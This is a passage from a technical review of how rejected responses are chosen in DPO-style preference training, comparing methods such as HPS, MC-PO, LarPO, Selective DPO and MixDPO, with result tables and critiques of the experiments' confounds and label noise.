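The margins are also small. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2.723 corresponds to a difference of 0.27 in implicit reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives the chosen response a 57% chance of being preferred, compared with 51% for DPO's margin of 0.349. Most of the advantage disappears at β = 0.25, where the margin is −0.146 with HPS and −0.206 without it. At β = 0.1, HPS also moved the policy farther from the reference model, with a divergence of 11.8 instead of 8.5, so part of the larger margin may reflect a larger change to the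 model.

The margin can grow without the answers getting better, and this is clearest when the number of responses per prompt changes. When Zou and colleagues increased that number from 5 to 100, HPS's margin rose from 0.60 to 2.72, but the independent reward stayed between 0.430 and 0.432.

The human ratings are better evidence of improvement, although they cover only 30 prompts and the lead over DPO is 0.11 points. A language model acting as judge preferred HPS on 59% of HH-RLHF prompts and DPO on 14%, with the rest ties. The judge's preference was similar on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the independent reward model scored HPS slightly lower there. For each metric, the evaluation used the best of five generated responses, which may differ from a typical one. HPS probably improves the answers somewhat, but much less than the large change in margin suggests.

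It is also unclear whether harder rejected responses caused the improvement. During training, κ rises from −5 to 5. At negative values, the sampler favours the responses with the lowest scores, so HPS spends about half of training on easy negatives. Robinson and colleagues did the reverse, lowering κ towards zero. The baseline always rejects the worst response, so the comparison shows that moving from easy to hard rejected responses beats always using the easiest, but random selection might have done as well.

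### MC-PO: sampling by implicit reward

Chen, Liu and colleagues measure hardness with the policy's own implicit reward, so their choice of rejected response changes as the policy learns. Their sampler follows from their derivation of the DPO loss, in which responses with a high $e^{\hat r}$ contribute most to the normalizing constant. The method, MC-PO, works as follows:

1. Before training, the trainer collects a chosen response and several candidates for rejection for each prompt.
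2. At each step, the trainer computes the candidates' implicit rewards under the current policy.
3. The trainer draws one candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r_i}$.
4. The policy trains on the resulting pair with the DPO loss.

Candidates with implicit rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 would be sampled with probabilities of 55%, 33% and 12%. At the first step, all implicit rewards are zero, so the sampler draws at random. Later, it is more likely to pick candidates whose probability under the model has risen most, or fallen least, since training began. *Conan-Embedding-v2* similarly replaces retrieval negatives that have become easy with others from a prepared pool. The extra scoring adds about 30% to training time.

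Most of the experiments use Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from different language models. The top-ranked response is the chosen one. Chen, Liu and colleagues discard the second-ranked response because its ranking below the first may be noise, which leaves five candidates for the rejected response. Some retrieval teams likewise skip the highest-ranked passages to avoid false negatives.

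A third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated its own six responses per prompt, and a larger Llama model picked the best. The table shows win rates (%) against GPT-4, averaged over three runs, on two tests of instruction following, AlpacaEval 2 (AE) and Arena-Hard (AH). The "online" methods in the last two rows generate new responses during training.

| Training | Mistral 7B, AE | Mistral 7B, AH | Llama 8B, AE | Llama 8B, AH | Llama 8B Instruct, AE | Llama 8B Instruct, AH |
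|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random rejected response | 25.1 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 60.3 | 64.2 | 75.9 |
| MC-PO | 30.9 | 52.8 | 35.8 | 63.8 | 66.9 | 76.7 |
| Online DPO, random rejected response | – | – | – | – | 72.6 | 73.3 |
| Online MC-PO | 30.5 | 52.9 | 39.7 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 77.7 |

This is a cleaner test than the one for HPS because DPO draws at random from the same candidates. MC-PO did better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 10.7 points. The largest gains are also the least certain, because DPO's results on Mistral varied between runs with standard deviations of 6.8 and 11.9 points, compared with 0.9 and 2.0 for MC-PO. The sampler may have both made training more stable and improved its results.

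### Sampling hard responses or always taking the hardest

Chen, Liu and colleagues compared their sampler with two fixed rules, one that always rejects the candidate with the highest implicit reward and one that always rejects the candidate with the lowest. Sampling worked best overall, though always rejecting the highest did about as well when all five candidates were available. Always rejecting the lowest produced worse models, and the results varied more between runs.

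The researchers then removed the best remaining candidates one at a time. Accuracy fell both with sampling and with always taking the highest-ranked candidate, which they attribute to the candidates' lower quality. But the pool also shrank from five candidates to one, so there were fewer to sample from.

Selecting rejected responses carefully helped more than adding data. With Llama 8B (not the Instruct version), using MC-PO to draw three rejected responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 35.8% to 37.4%, while random selection raised it by less than a percentage point. Training on a separate pair for every candidate gave 34.2% and took four times as long.

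As described in the previous section, near-copies of the chosen response, made by swapping two tokens, ruined DPO training. When the researchers added one such copy to each pool of candidates, MC-PO reached a 29.0% win rate on AlpacaEval and DPO with random selection reached 23.6%. They conclude that MC-PO is robust to this kind of noise, but its sampler only reduced the damage. The copies lowered MC-PO's win rate by about 7 points and DPO's by about 10.

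### LarPO: the language model as a retriever

*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) extends the analogy with search by treating the prompt as a query, all possible responses as the collection, and the language model as a retriever that finds good responses. The reward model corresponds to the reranker, which re-sorts the retriever's results. Training the language model on the reward model's judgments then resembles training a retriever on data labeled by a cross-encoder, as in *RocketQA*.

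Jin and colleagues also point out that a language model scores possible next tokens much as a retriever scores passages against a query. It takes the dot product of a vector for the text so far and a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The similarity holds for only one token at a time. As they acknowledge, the model can score its entire vocabulary at every position, so it doesn't need to sample negative tokens. The choice of negatives matters only for whole responses, because there are too many possible responses to score them all.

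Their method, LarPO, trains in rounds:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The trainer adds the responses from earlier rounds and ranks them all.
4. The policy trains on responses from the top and bottom of the ranking, and the next round begins with the updated policy.

#### Four levels of hardness on GSM8K

To test whether harder negatives help, Jin and colleagues trained Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They used DPO for three rounds, always with a correct solution as the chosen response. The rejected response came from one of four sources, listed here from easiest to hardest:

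- a response to an unrelated prompt from another dataset
- a response to a different GSM8K problem
- a wrong solution to the same problem, generated at a temperature of 1
- a wrong solution to the same problem, generated at a temperature of 0.7

(This temperature controls how random the generated text is and is separate from τ in the contrastive loss. At a low temperature, the model mostly picks its most likely tokens.) Accuracy on new problems rose with each level of hardness.

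The rejected responses at the two easiest levels resemble in-batch negatives because they answer a different question. A model can reject them without checking any arithmetic, just as a retriever can reject most random passages by topic alone. The result therefore agrees with the retrieval findings and with Cai and colleagues' finding that gibberish makes a poor rejected response.

The comparison between the two temperatures is more specific to language models. A wrong solution generated at 0.7 is closer to the mistakes that the model makes in normal use. "Hard" here means that the policy gives the response a high probability, which doesn't imply a high implicit reward. In LarPO's algorithm, the reference model is the policy at the start of each round, so every implicit reward starts at zero and all pairs have the same DPO weight, whatever the temperature. At least at first, the benefit of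 harder responses must therefore come from their more useful gradients.

#### When the temperature is too low

In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues varied the temperature and measured performance on AlpacaEval 2. Lowering the temperature improved performance down to about 1 for Mistral 7B and about 0.9 for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Below these values, the trained models got worse because the responses to each prompt had become almost identical, so the reward model had little basis for ranking them.

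In this experiment, the chosen and rejected responses came from the same set of samples, so lowering the temperature changed both, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of harder negatives. On GSM8K, by contrast, a temperature of 0.7 worked well, perhaps because one answer is still correct and the other wrong even when the texts are otherwise alike. The useful level of hardness may depend on how reliably someone can tell that the rejected response is worse.

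### Pairwise and listwise losses

LarPO also replaces DPO's pairwise loss with losses that compare more than two responses. The contrastive version is the Softmax-DPO loss from the previous section. The other two use a ranking $y_1,\dots,y_m$ from best to worst:

$$L_{\text{LambdaRank}}=-\sum_{i<j}\log\sigma(\hat r_i-\hat r_j),\qquad L_{\text{ListMLE}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{e^{\hat r_i}+\dots+e^{\hat r_m}}$$

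The LambdaRank version sums the DPO loss over every pair in the ranking. ListMLE instead uses the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a sequence of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of those remaining, and so on.

The table shows win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, and scores out of 1 on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions.

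| Loss | Responses generated per prompt | Gemma 2 2B, AlpacaEval | Gemma 2 2B, MixEval-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | Mistral 7B, MixEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise (DPO) | 2 | 41.4 | 0.338 | 36.4 | 0.411 |
| Contrastive | 4 | 43.4 | 0.332 | 38.4 | 0.434 |
| ListMLE | 4 | 49.8 | 0.356 | 38.0 | 0.420 |
| LambdaRank | 4 | 43.8 | 0.356 | 40.3 | 0.440 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that listwise losses generally beat pairwise and contrastive ones because they use more of the ranking. But the pairwise runs generated two responses per prompt and the others generated four. The best of four responses is usually better than the best of two, so the other losses also learned from chosen responses of higher quality. A fair comparison would give DPO, a pairwise loss, the best and worst of the same four responses.

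In HPS's experiments, by contrast, the loss over the full ranking received lower human ratings than the pairwise loss (3.69 versus 3.82). This full-ranking loss is the same Plackett-Luce loss as ListMLE. Zou and colleagues object that it teaches the model to prefer a harmful response to an even more harmful one. Most of the comparisons are between rejected responses when each prompt has around 100 responses, but far fewer are when it has four, which could explain why the two studies disagree.

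### What explains LarPO's headline gain?

The main result is an average relative improvement of 38.9% on AlpacaEval 2. This figure matches the LambdaRank version's average gain over SimPO, the best baseline, across two models and two ways of computing the win rate. The gains are 62% and 79% for a Mistral model with only basic fine-tuning, but 2% and 12% for the instruction-tuned version.

Iterative DPO is a closer comparison because it also trains in rounds on new responses. LarPO's contrastive version beat it by about 12 points on both models (31.6% to 18.9%, and 32.7% to 20.4%). Several changes contribute to this gap:

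- LarPO generated ten responses per prompt and iterative DPO generated two.
- It used a different loss with three rejected responses instead of one.
- It kept responses from earlier rounds.
- The researchers chose its sampling temperature from five values.

The ten responses alone could account for much of the gain, because they make the chosen responses better. In a separate test, performance improved as the number of responses rose from four to ten, but by less at each step. Using a stronger reward model raised the contrastive version's score by about another 10 points on both models.

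The rejected responses in the headline experiment are also the easiest available by the reward model's score, since they are the two or three lowest-scoring of the ten, depending on the loss. They are hard only in the sense that the policy wrote them. The GSM8K experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for harder negatives than the headline result.

### Choosing near-miss solutions with a verifier

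In mathematics, a final answer is right or wrong, which should make rejected responses easier to label. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, look for solutions that are mostly right but contain a decisive error. They use an automatic checker, or verifier, that compares each solution with a reference solution and gives it six error scores. These cover the meaning of the steps, missing or extra steps, their order, logical contradictions, errors in formulas or arithmetic, and the final answer. Their weighted sum is the solution's "wrongness":

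$$0.25\,s_{\text{ans}}+0.20\,s_{\text{logic}}+0.15\,(s_{\text{sym}}+s_{\text{sem}}+s_{\text{struct}})+0.10\,s_{\text{order}}$$

In one example, John buys four notebooks at \$3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a \$20 bill. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted price as \$10.80 but then subtracts the undiscounted \$12 from \$20, giving \$8 in change. The answer score is 1, the logic score is 0.41 because the last two steps conflict, and the other scores are at most 0.12. The solution's wrongness is 0.37.

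The pipeline starts with about 600,000 solutions and removes those that are unusable, trivially correct or completely wrong, which leaves about 280,000. From these, it selects about 10,000 pairs in which the rejected solution has a wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and at least one high structural or logical error score. Because a wrong final answer adds only 0.25 to wrongness, the lower limit excludes some of the closest misses, possibly including solutions with a single small slip on the last line.

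The training loss is DPO with a weight for each pair. The raw weight is

$$w = \text{wrongness} + (1-c) + \frac{p}{100}$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence in the final answer and $p$ is the solution's perplexity, which is high when the model finds the text surprising. The trainer then moves the weights towards 1, so a pair with twice the average raw weight counts only 1.3 times as much as an average one. The weights partly work against the selection rule, which looks for wrong solutions that the model is confident about, whereas the weights favour those it is unsure about.

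Lu and colleagues compared this method with DPO trained on random pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, using models with 1.5 billion parameters. The numbers are percentages of correct answers, and MATH is a set of competition problems harder than those in GSM8K.

| Starting model | Test | Before DPO | Random pairs | Verifier-selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | MATH | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 |
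| Qwen2.5 Instruct | GSM8K | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Same, fine-tuned on mathematics | MATH | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 |
| Same, fine-tuned on mathematics | GSM8K | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math Instruct | MATH | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math Instruct | GSM8K | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

Random pairs lowered accuracy on MATH for all three models, while verifier-selected pairs raised accuracy on both tests. These differences were larger than the spread between runs, which was at most 0.7 points.

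The gain may not come from hardness, though. Lu and colleagues suggest that random pairs hurt performance on MATH because they were noisy. A solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a wrong one can contain mostly sound steps that DPO then makes less likely. The verifier removes some flawed solutions from the chosen side and also selects the rejected ones, so the gain could come from cleaner labels, higher-quality chosen solutions, harder rejected ones or the weights.

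A verifier can also create false negatives. Three of its scores compare the solution with a reference, so a correct solution that uses a different approach can score badly on all three. If the scores for meaning, missing or extra steps, and order are each 0.8, wrongness is 0.32 even when everything else is correct, and the method could reject a valid solution. Negatives mined by a retriever have the same problem when the dataset lists only one of several valid passages.

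### On-policy responses and refreshed negatives

The methods differ in whether their rejected responses keep up with the policy.

| Method | Measure of hardness | Source of rejected responses | Updated during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Reward-model score | Mostly another language model | No, apart from the schedule for κ |
| MC-PO | Implicit reward | Fixed pool | The selection changes but the pool does not |
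| Online MC-PO | Implicit reward | Current policy | Yes, for each third of training |
| LarPO | Sampling temperature | Current policy | Yes, every round |
| Verifier-selected pairs | Error scores and confidence | Fixed pool | No |

Responses sampled from the current version of the model are called on-policy. Jin and colleagues compare generating them in rounds with ANCE, which searches the collection again with the latest retriever to find new negatives. In both cases, the reason to refresh is that training on a fixed dataset penalizes only the mistakes it contains. If DPO makes the \$8 solution less likely, the probability has to go to other solutions, and some of it may go to a mistake that isn't in the data. New samples from the updated model would reveal that mistake, just as a new search reveals a passage that has moved up the ranking.

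Chen, Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence by comparing online MC-PO with MC-PO on a fixed pool. On AlpacaEval, the online version scored 5.7 points higher with Llama 8B Instruct and 3.9 points higher with the other Llama model, but no higher with Mistral. On Arena-Hard, the gains were at most 1 point.

Online DPO with random rejected responses also reached 72.6% on AlpacaEval, so the gain on that test seems to come from the new responses and not from selecting hard ones. (The two scores agree to the second decimal place, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.) On Arena-Hard, online DPO scored 2.6 points lower than ordinary DPO, while the hard sampler scored higher than both. New responses and hard selection may therefore help with different things, but the evidence comes from one model and two tests.

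Research on mathematics offers another, indirect comparison. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model, had it generate 20 solutions per problem, and paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. DPO on these pairs raised accuracy on MATH from 23.3% to 25.0%, whereas random pairs lowered it in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Lu and colleagues say their solutions came from a 7-billion-parameter model, larger than the one they trained, and suggest that this mismatch may limit the improvement. The two studies used different models and procedures, so the source of the solutions is only one possible reason for the difference.

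These results don't show that fresh negatives help preference optimization for the same reason they help retrieval. ANCE replaces only the negatives, while the online preference methods replace the chosen responses too. As the policy improves, so do its best new responses, and training on better answers would help even if the rejected responses stayed the same. A proper test would keep the chosen responses fixed and regenerate only the rejected ones. Researchers could then check whether the policy had already learned to avoid the old mistakes, much as Zhan and colleagues tracked how far listed passages fell in the ranking.

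Old responses can also remain useful. With DPO on Gemma 2 2B, Jin and colleagues obtained a win rate of 66.6% when each round used only new responses and 72.5% when it also used responses from all earlier rounds. After adjusting for length, the difference was much smaller, 55.1% against 56.0%. A larger pool also makes it easier to find a clearly good response and a clearly bad one. STAR worked well with a static list of hard negatives once random ones were added, so keeping negatives up to date may matter less than having a varied set.

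Refreshing also carries a risk in both fields. A better retriever ranks more valid passages near the top, so its new hard negatives include more false negatives. Similarly, a better policy generates fewer bad responses, so the response that the reward model ranks lowest may be nearly as good as the chosen one. Choosing harder rejected responses makes these near-ties even more common.

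## When the chosen and rejected responses are too close in quality

Preference data contain many near-ties even before anyone selects harder rejected responses. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs, includes language-model ratings of each response. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the two responses differ by less than one point in about half of the pairs. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three subsets, with large, medium and small rating gaps. The smaller the gap, the worse the trained model did on AlpacaEval 2 and the more slowly its training loss fell.

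### Moving the rejected response up and down

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested the effect of closeness more systematically. They had each of four Llama and Mistral models write 200 responses to every UltraFeedback prompt and scored the responses with a reward model. For each prompt, they computed the mean score μ and standard deviation σ, then picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets for each model and ran DPO separately on each dataset, which produced 84 trained models.

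The best pair in most cases was μ + 2σ as the chosen response and μ − 2σ as the rejected one. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this pair gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2. With μ + σ as the rejected response, the win rate was only 34.6%.

Xiao and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on this model with 400 responses per prompt. The table gives length-adjusted win rates in percent. The model scored 23.8% before DPO.

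| Rejected response | Chosen response: highest score | Chosen response: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

Training on even the closest pairs improved the model, but it missed most of the possible gain. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rejected response at μ + 2σ scores higher than about 98% of the model's responses, so DPO was lowering the probability of some of the model's best answers.

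The size of the gap doesn't fully explain the win rate. The highest of 400 normally distributed scores lies about 3σ above the mean, so pairing it with a rejected response at μ + σ gives a gap of roughly 2σ. That pair had a win rate of 42.3%, while the pair μ + 2σ and μ, which has the same gap, had 46.8%. At a gap of about 1σ, the win rates were 35.2% and 28.4%. In both comparisons, the model did worse when trained on the pair with the higher-scoring rejected response.

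The lowest-scoring response was also a poor choice for the rejected response. When Xiao and colleagues always paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, the win rate fell from 45.2% with five responses per prompt to 42.0% with 400, even though the training loss reached lower values. They describe this as overfitting to outliers and argue that the DPO loss saturates when the two scores are far apart. But the loss depends on implicit rewards, not on the reward model's scores. Perhaps the worst of 400 responses is often such an obvious failure that the model learns as little from it as it did from gibberish in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

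Xiao and colleagues recommend using the highest-scoring of all the responses as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the rejected one. They treat the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but on average it lies only about 1.2σ below the mean. The rule still works, which is consistent with the table, where every rejected response between μ − 2σ and μ did about equally well. With this rule, win rates generally rose as the number of responses grew from 5 to 200.

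### Selective DPO

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) select pairs by how hard they are to learn. They split the data in half, train one model on each half with DPO, and compute each model's loss on the half it hasn't seen. They do this for three random splits and average the losses. A high loss means that what the model learned from other pairs points to the wrong response. The resulting ranking had correlations of about 0.93 with the order in which models learned held-out pairs during training.

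Selective DPO trains on only the easier half of UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2 (AE), with and without length adjustment, and on Arena-Hard (AH). The following sections explain label flipping and label smoothing, two remedies for wrong labels.

| Training | Mistral 7B, AE | Mistral 7B, AE adjusted | Mistral 7B, AH | Llama 3 8B, AE | Llama 3 8B, AE adjusted | Llama 3 8B, AH |
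|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.5 | 15.1 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 18.2 | 15.9 |
| DPO with label flipping | 13.1 | 15.4 | 10.9 | 15.9 | 19.1 | 16.2 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 12.7 | 15.2 | 10.2 | 14.8 | 17.7 | 15.7 |
| Selective DPO | 28.9 | 27.1 | 17.0 | 25.3 | 24.9 | 24.1 |

The method also presents the pairs from easy to hard, but shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well. The gain therefore comes from leaving out the hard pairs.

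Some of Selective DPO's gain also comes from longer answers, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. When Pang and colleagues retested the method on Llama 3 8B with GPT-4.1 as the judge, Selective DPO had a raw win rate of 30.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 16.8% for DPO. The length-adjusted win rates were 8.9% for Selective DPO and 9.4% for DPO.

Dropping difficult pairs can also weaken some of the model's skills. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, Mistral's accuracy was 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the data instead of half raised it to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues explain that mathematics questions are often among the difficult pairs, and that the model often gave the right answer in the wrong format.

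### Difficult pairs are not necessarily close pairs

A pair can be difficult for a model even if its two responses differ greatly in quality. Gao and colleagues also used a smaller dataset, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, and printed its three pairs with the highest loss. One prompt asks the model to punctuate the phrase "Stunning coastal world Ferry trip along the Inside Passage". The rejected response does only that. The chosen response also adds a long, unrequested description of the coast, which makes it clearly the worse answer, so the pair is mislabeled.

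In another of the three, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The rejected response is "Yes," and the chosen one gushes about going to the World Cup. In the easiest pairs, the gushing responses are rejected, so a model trained on other pairs learns to avoid this style. Its loss on the World Cup pair is high because the label contradicts the rest of the data.

Near the 60th percentile of difficulty, where the model's performance begins to decline, the printed example pairs are labeled correctly but require particular skills. One involves adding two long numbers, and another involves translating Japanese into Filipino. A small model may be unable to tell which response is right, although the difference is clear to anyone who can do the task.

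Measured score gaps don't predict difficulty well either. Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups, and found that the gaps measured by GPT-4 and a reward model overlapped heavily between groups. Pang and colleagues report a clear correlation between rating gap and loss, but they write that pairs with larger gaps have a higher loss. This may be a slip, since one would expect the opposite if small gaps made pairs difficult.

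Two responses with similar ratings can still be very different texts. In Pang and colleagues' data, the embeddings of the two responses tended to be farther apart when the rating gap was small than when it was large. They suspect this reflects a weakness of the embedding model, but two good answers to an open question can easily have little in common.

### Are the labels wrong?

Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs do harm mainly because they exceed the model's capacity, rather than because their labels are wrong. To test this, they sorted the Argilla data from easy to difficult, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the most difficult 40%, and trained Mistral 7B on the result. Performance still dropped when training reached the difficult pairs.

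This test is strong evidence only against the idea that nearly all the difficult labels are wrong. If 30% of the difficult pairs had wrong labels, swapping all of them would leave 70% wrong. If half were wrong, half would still be wrong after the swap. If the two responses in a pair are equally good, neither label is correct, so swapping them doesn't help.

The label flipping in the table above is more selective because it swaps the labels only on pairs where a reward model disagrees with them. It raised scores by less than a point. Flipping helps only if the reward model is right more often than the original labels, and that is least certain when the responses are close in quality.

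The paper's own examples complicate its argument. Gao and colleagues describe the most difficult pairs as probably mislabelled, unusual in style or conceptually complex, so wrong labels may be common among these pairs even if most of the difficult half is difficult for other reasons.

### Is the model too small?

The main evidence for limited capacity comes from Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. Gao and colleagues trained each on the Argilla data, sorted from easy to difficult, in ten runs per size, then fitted a curve to find the share of the data at which performance peaked. The peak came at 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

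A wrong label is wrong for a model of any size, so if wrong labels were the only problem, a larger model should not benefit from more of the difficult pairs. Capacity evidently plays some part. But larger models may also rank the data better. If the 14-billion-parameter model places the wrong labels closer to the end of its ranking, it can use more of the data before reaching them.

Gao and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with the ranking from the 3-billion-parameter one. This helped moderately, but less than the larger model's own ranking did. Difficulty therefore seems to depend partly on the pair and partly on the model.

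### How often labels are wrong in close pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one response's true reward exceeds the other's by Δ, a rater prefers the worse response with probability σ(−Δ).

| True reward gap Δ | Labels that favour the worse response |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 5% |

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of how noisy real preference labels are. Its reward model, which predicts which of two responses a person preferred, agreed with the human label on 73% of summary pairs and 70% of assistant reply pairs. If the model always picked the response with the higher true reward, 27% and 30% of the labels would favour the worse response. The model also makes mistakes, so the labels are probably less noisy than that.

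Such noise does not automatically mislead DPO. Take two responses, and let $m$ be the first one's implicit reward minus the second's. If raters prefer the first with probability $p$, the average push on $m$ is

$$p\,\sigma(-m) - (1-p)\,\sigma(m) = p-\sigma(m)$$

The first term comes from labels that favour the first response, and the second from labels that favour the other. The average push is zero when $\sigma(m)=p$, which under Bradley-Terry means $m$ equals the true gap. For an exact tie, $p$ is 0.5 and the average push is zero from the start, because the labels push equally often in both directions.

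But the average push can be much smaller than the individual pushes. At the start of training, every label pushes with a strength of 0.5. For a true gap of 3, the average push is 0.45, so nearly all the training goes in the right direction. For a gap of 0.5, the average is only 0.12, because most of the pushes cancel out. It takes about 70 pairs with a gap of 0.5 to match the signal-to-noise ratio of one pair with a gap of 3.

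The noise also cancels only across many pairs, because a dataset usually has one label for each. The loss on that label keeps falling as the margin grows, so a model that memorises its training data will learn the wrong labels too.

Pang and colleagues trained models on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had exactly the same rating. The length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B fell from 3.7% to 2.7% when both responses were good and to 2.9% when both were poor. Mistral's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% with good pairs and 3.3% with poor ones. Small changes in opposite directions would be expected if the pushes mostly cancel. But Llama's raw win rate fell more clearly, from 10.2% to between 6% and 8%, so training on ties may do some harm.

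### Why false negatives in retrieval don't cancel

When the retriever mines a valid passage that has no label, the trainer always uses it as a negative. In the formula above, $p$ is then 1 even though the passage is as good as the labelled positive, so the push on $m$ is $1-\sigma(m)$, which never reaches zero. If raters labelled 100 similar ties at random, about 50 labels would push in each direction, but here all 100 push the unlabelled passage down.

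Preference data have the same problem when the procedure, rather than a rater, decides which response to reject. HPS, for example, keeps the chosen response fixed and favours high-scoring rejected ones. If some of these are as good as the chosen response, training penalises them every time. The mathematics verifier can cause the same problem by rejecting correct solutions that take an unusual approach.

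A biased judge also makes errors that don't average out. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia et al., 2026) lists known biases of language models used as judges, including preferences for longer answers, the answer shown first and the output of similar models. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 80% of the time. The average training push towards the longer answer starts at 0.3 and falls to zero only when that answer's implicit reward is 1.4 higher than the other's. Such biases matter most in close pairs, because there is little difference in quality to outweigh them.

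The harm from close pairs therefore depends on where their labels come from. Random labeling errors mainly waste training, but consistent errors train the model toward a preference that people don't have. Collecting more data reduces the effect of only the random errors.

### Using close pairs without the rejected response

Pang and colleagues argue that close pairs are still useful if the trainer ignores the rejected response. Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, starting with the largest gaps. For the remaining 7,387 pairs, it uses supervised fine-tuning, which makes the chosen response more likely. The chosen response may still be a good answer to learn from even if it is no better than the rejected one.

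The table shows win rates in percent for Llama 3 8B. In the last row, the closest tenth of the pairs is swapped with the next-closest tenth, so DPO trains on the closest pairs.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 16.8 | 9.4 | 20.4 |
| MixDPO, fine-tuning on gaps below 0.5 | 36.7 | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| MixDPO, fine-tuning on gaps below 1 | 25.5 | 6.5 | – |
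| MixDPO, fine-tuning on gaps below 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 | – |
| MixDPO with two groups swapped | 30.3 | 8.7 | – |

MixDPO did much better than DPO on AlpacaEval but worse on Arena-Hard. For Mistral 7B, it raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 5.1% to 7.7% and left the Arena-Hard score almost unchanged.

The benefit also depends strongly on the threshold. At 1.5, fine-tuning covers about half the data, and the length-adjusted score is almost back to the starting model's 3.7%. The swapped run lost the method's entire length-adjusted advantage over DPO, although Pang and colleagues present it as evidence that the method tolerates errors in the ratings.

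Even at the best threshold, it isn't clear that the close pairs themselves are valuable. Pang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on them improved the length-adjusted score more than dropping them did, and say that this stage counteracts the tendency towards overly long answers. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses of other pairs might do the same. A run that used randomly selected pairs for this stage would show whether the close pairs matter.

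### Losses that allow for noisy labels

Label smoothing changes the loss on the assumption that each label is wrong with probability ε. In DPO, where it is also known as cDPO, the loss for one pair becomes

$$L = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

with $m$ now the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. This loss is lowest at $m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, so the margin no longer grows without limit. Gao and colleagues set ε to 0.4, which puts the target margin at 0.41 for every pair. The results in their table are almost the same as for ordinary DPO, and slightly worse for Llama.

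A likely reason is that one error rate can't suit all pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, an error rate of 0.4 is about right for a pair with a true reward gap of 0.4, but far too high for a pair with a gap of 3. The debiased contrastive loss has a similar weakness when it uses a single class prior for classes of unequal size. InfoNCA's reward-based targets avoid this problem, but they require accurate reward scores for close responses.

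Another approach is to adjust β. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu et al., 2026) cites win rates (in percent) from an earlier method, β-DPO, which show that the best β depends on the reward gap in the data.

| Data | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gaps | 43 | 37 | 33 |
| Large gaps | 7 | 28 | 31 |

Fan and colleagues explain this with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and trains the chosen one's lead, $d$, to exceed a margin γ after multiplication by β. Ignoring γ, each pair receives a push of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta d)$. Raising β from 5 to 10 increases the push from 4.6 to 9.9 if the policy ranks the pair wrongly by 0.5, and reduces it from 0.38 to 0.07 if the policy ranks it correctly by 0.5. A large β therefore concentrates training on pairs where the policy disagrees with the label. Liu and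 colleagues similarly describe a larger β as placing more trust in the labels. That trust is less justified when the two responses are close in quality, which may be why a small β works better for such pairs.

The gap in this analysis is a gap in the policy's own log-probabilities, so it need not match the one that a rater sees.

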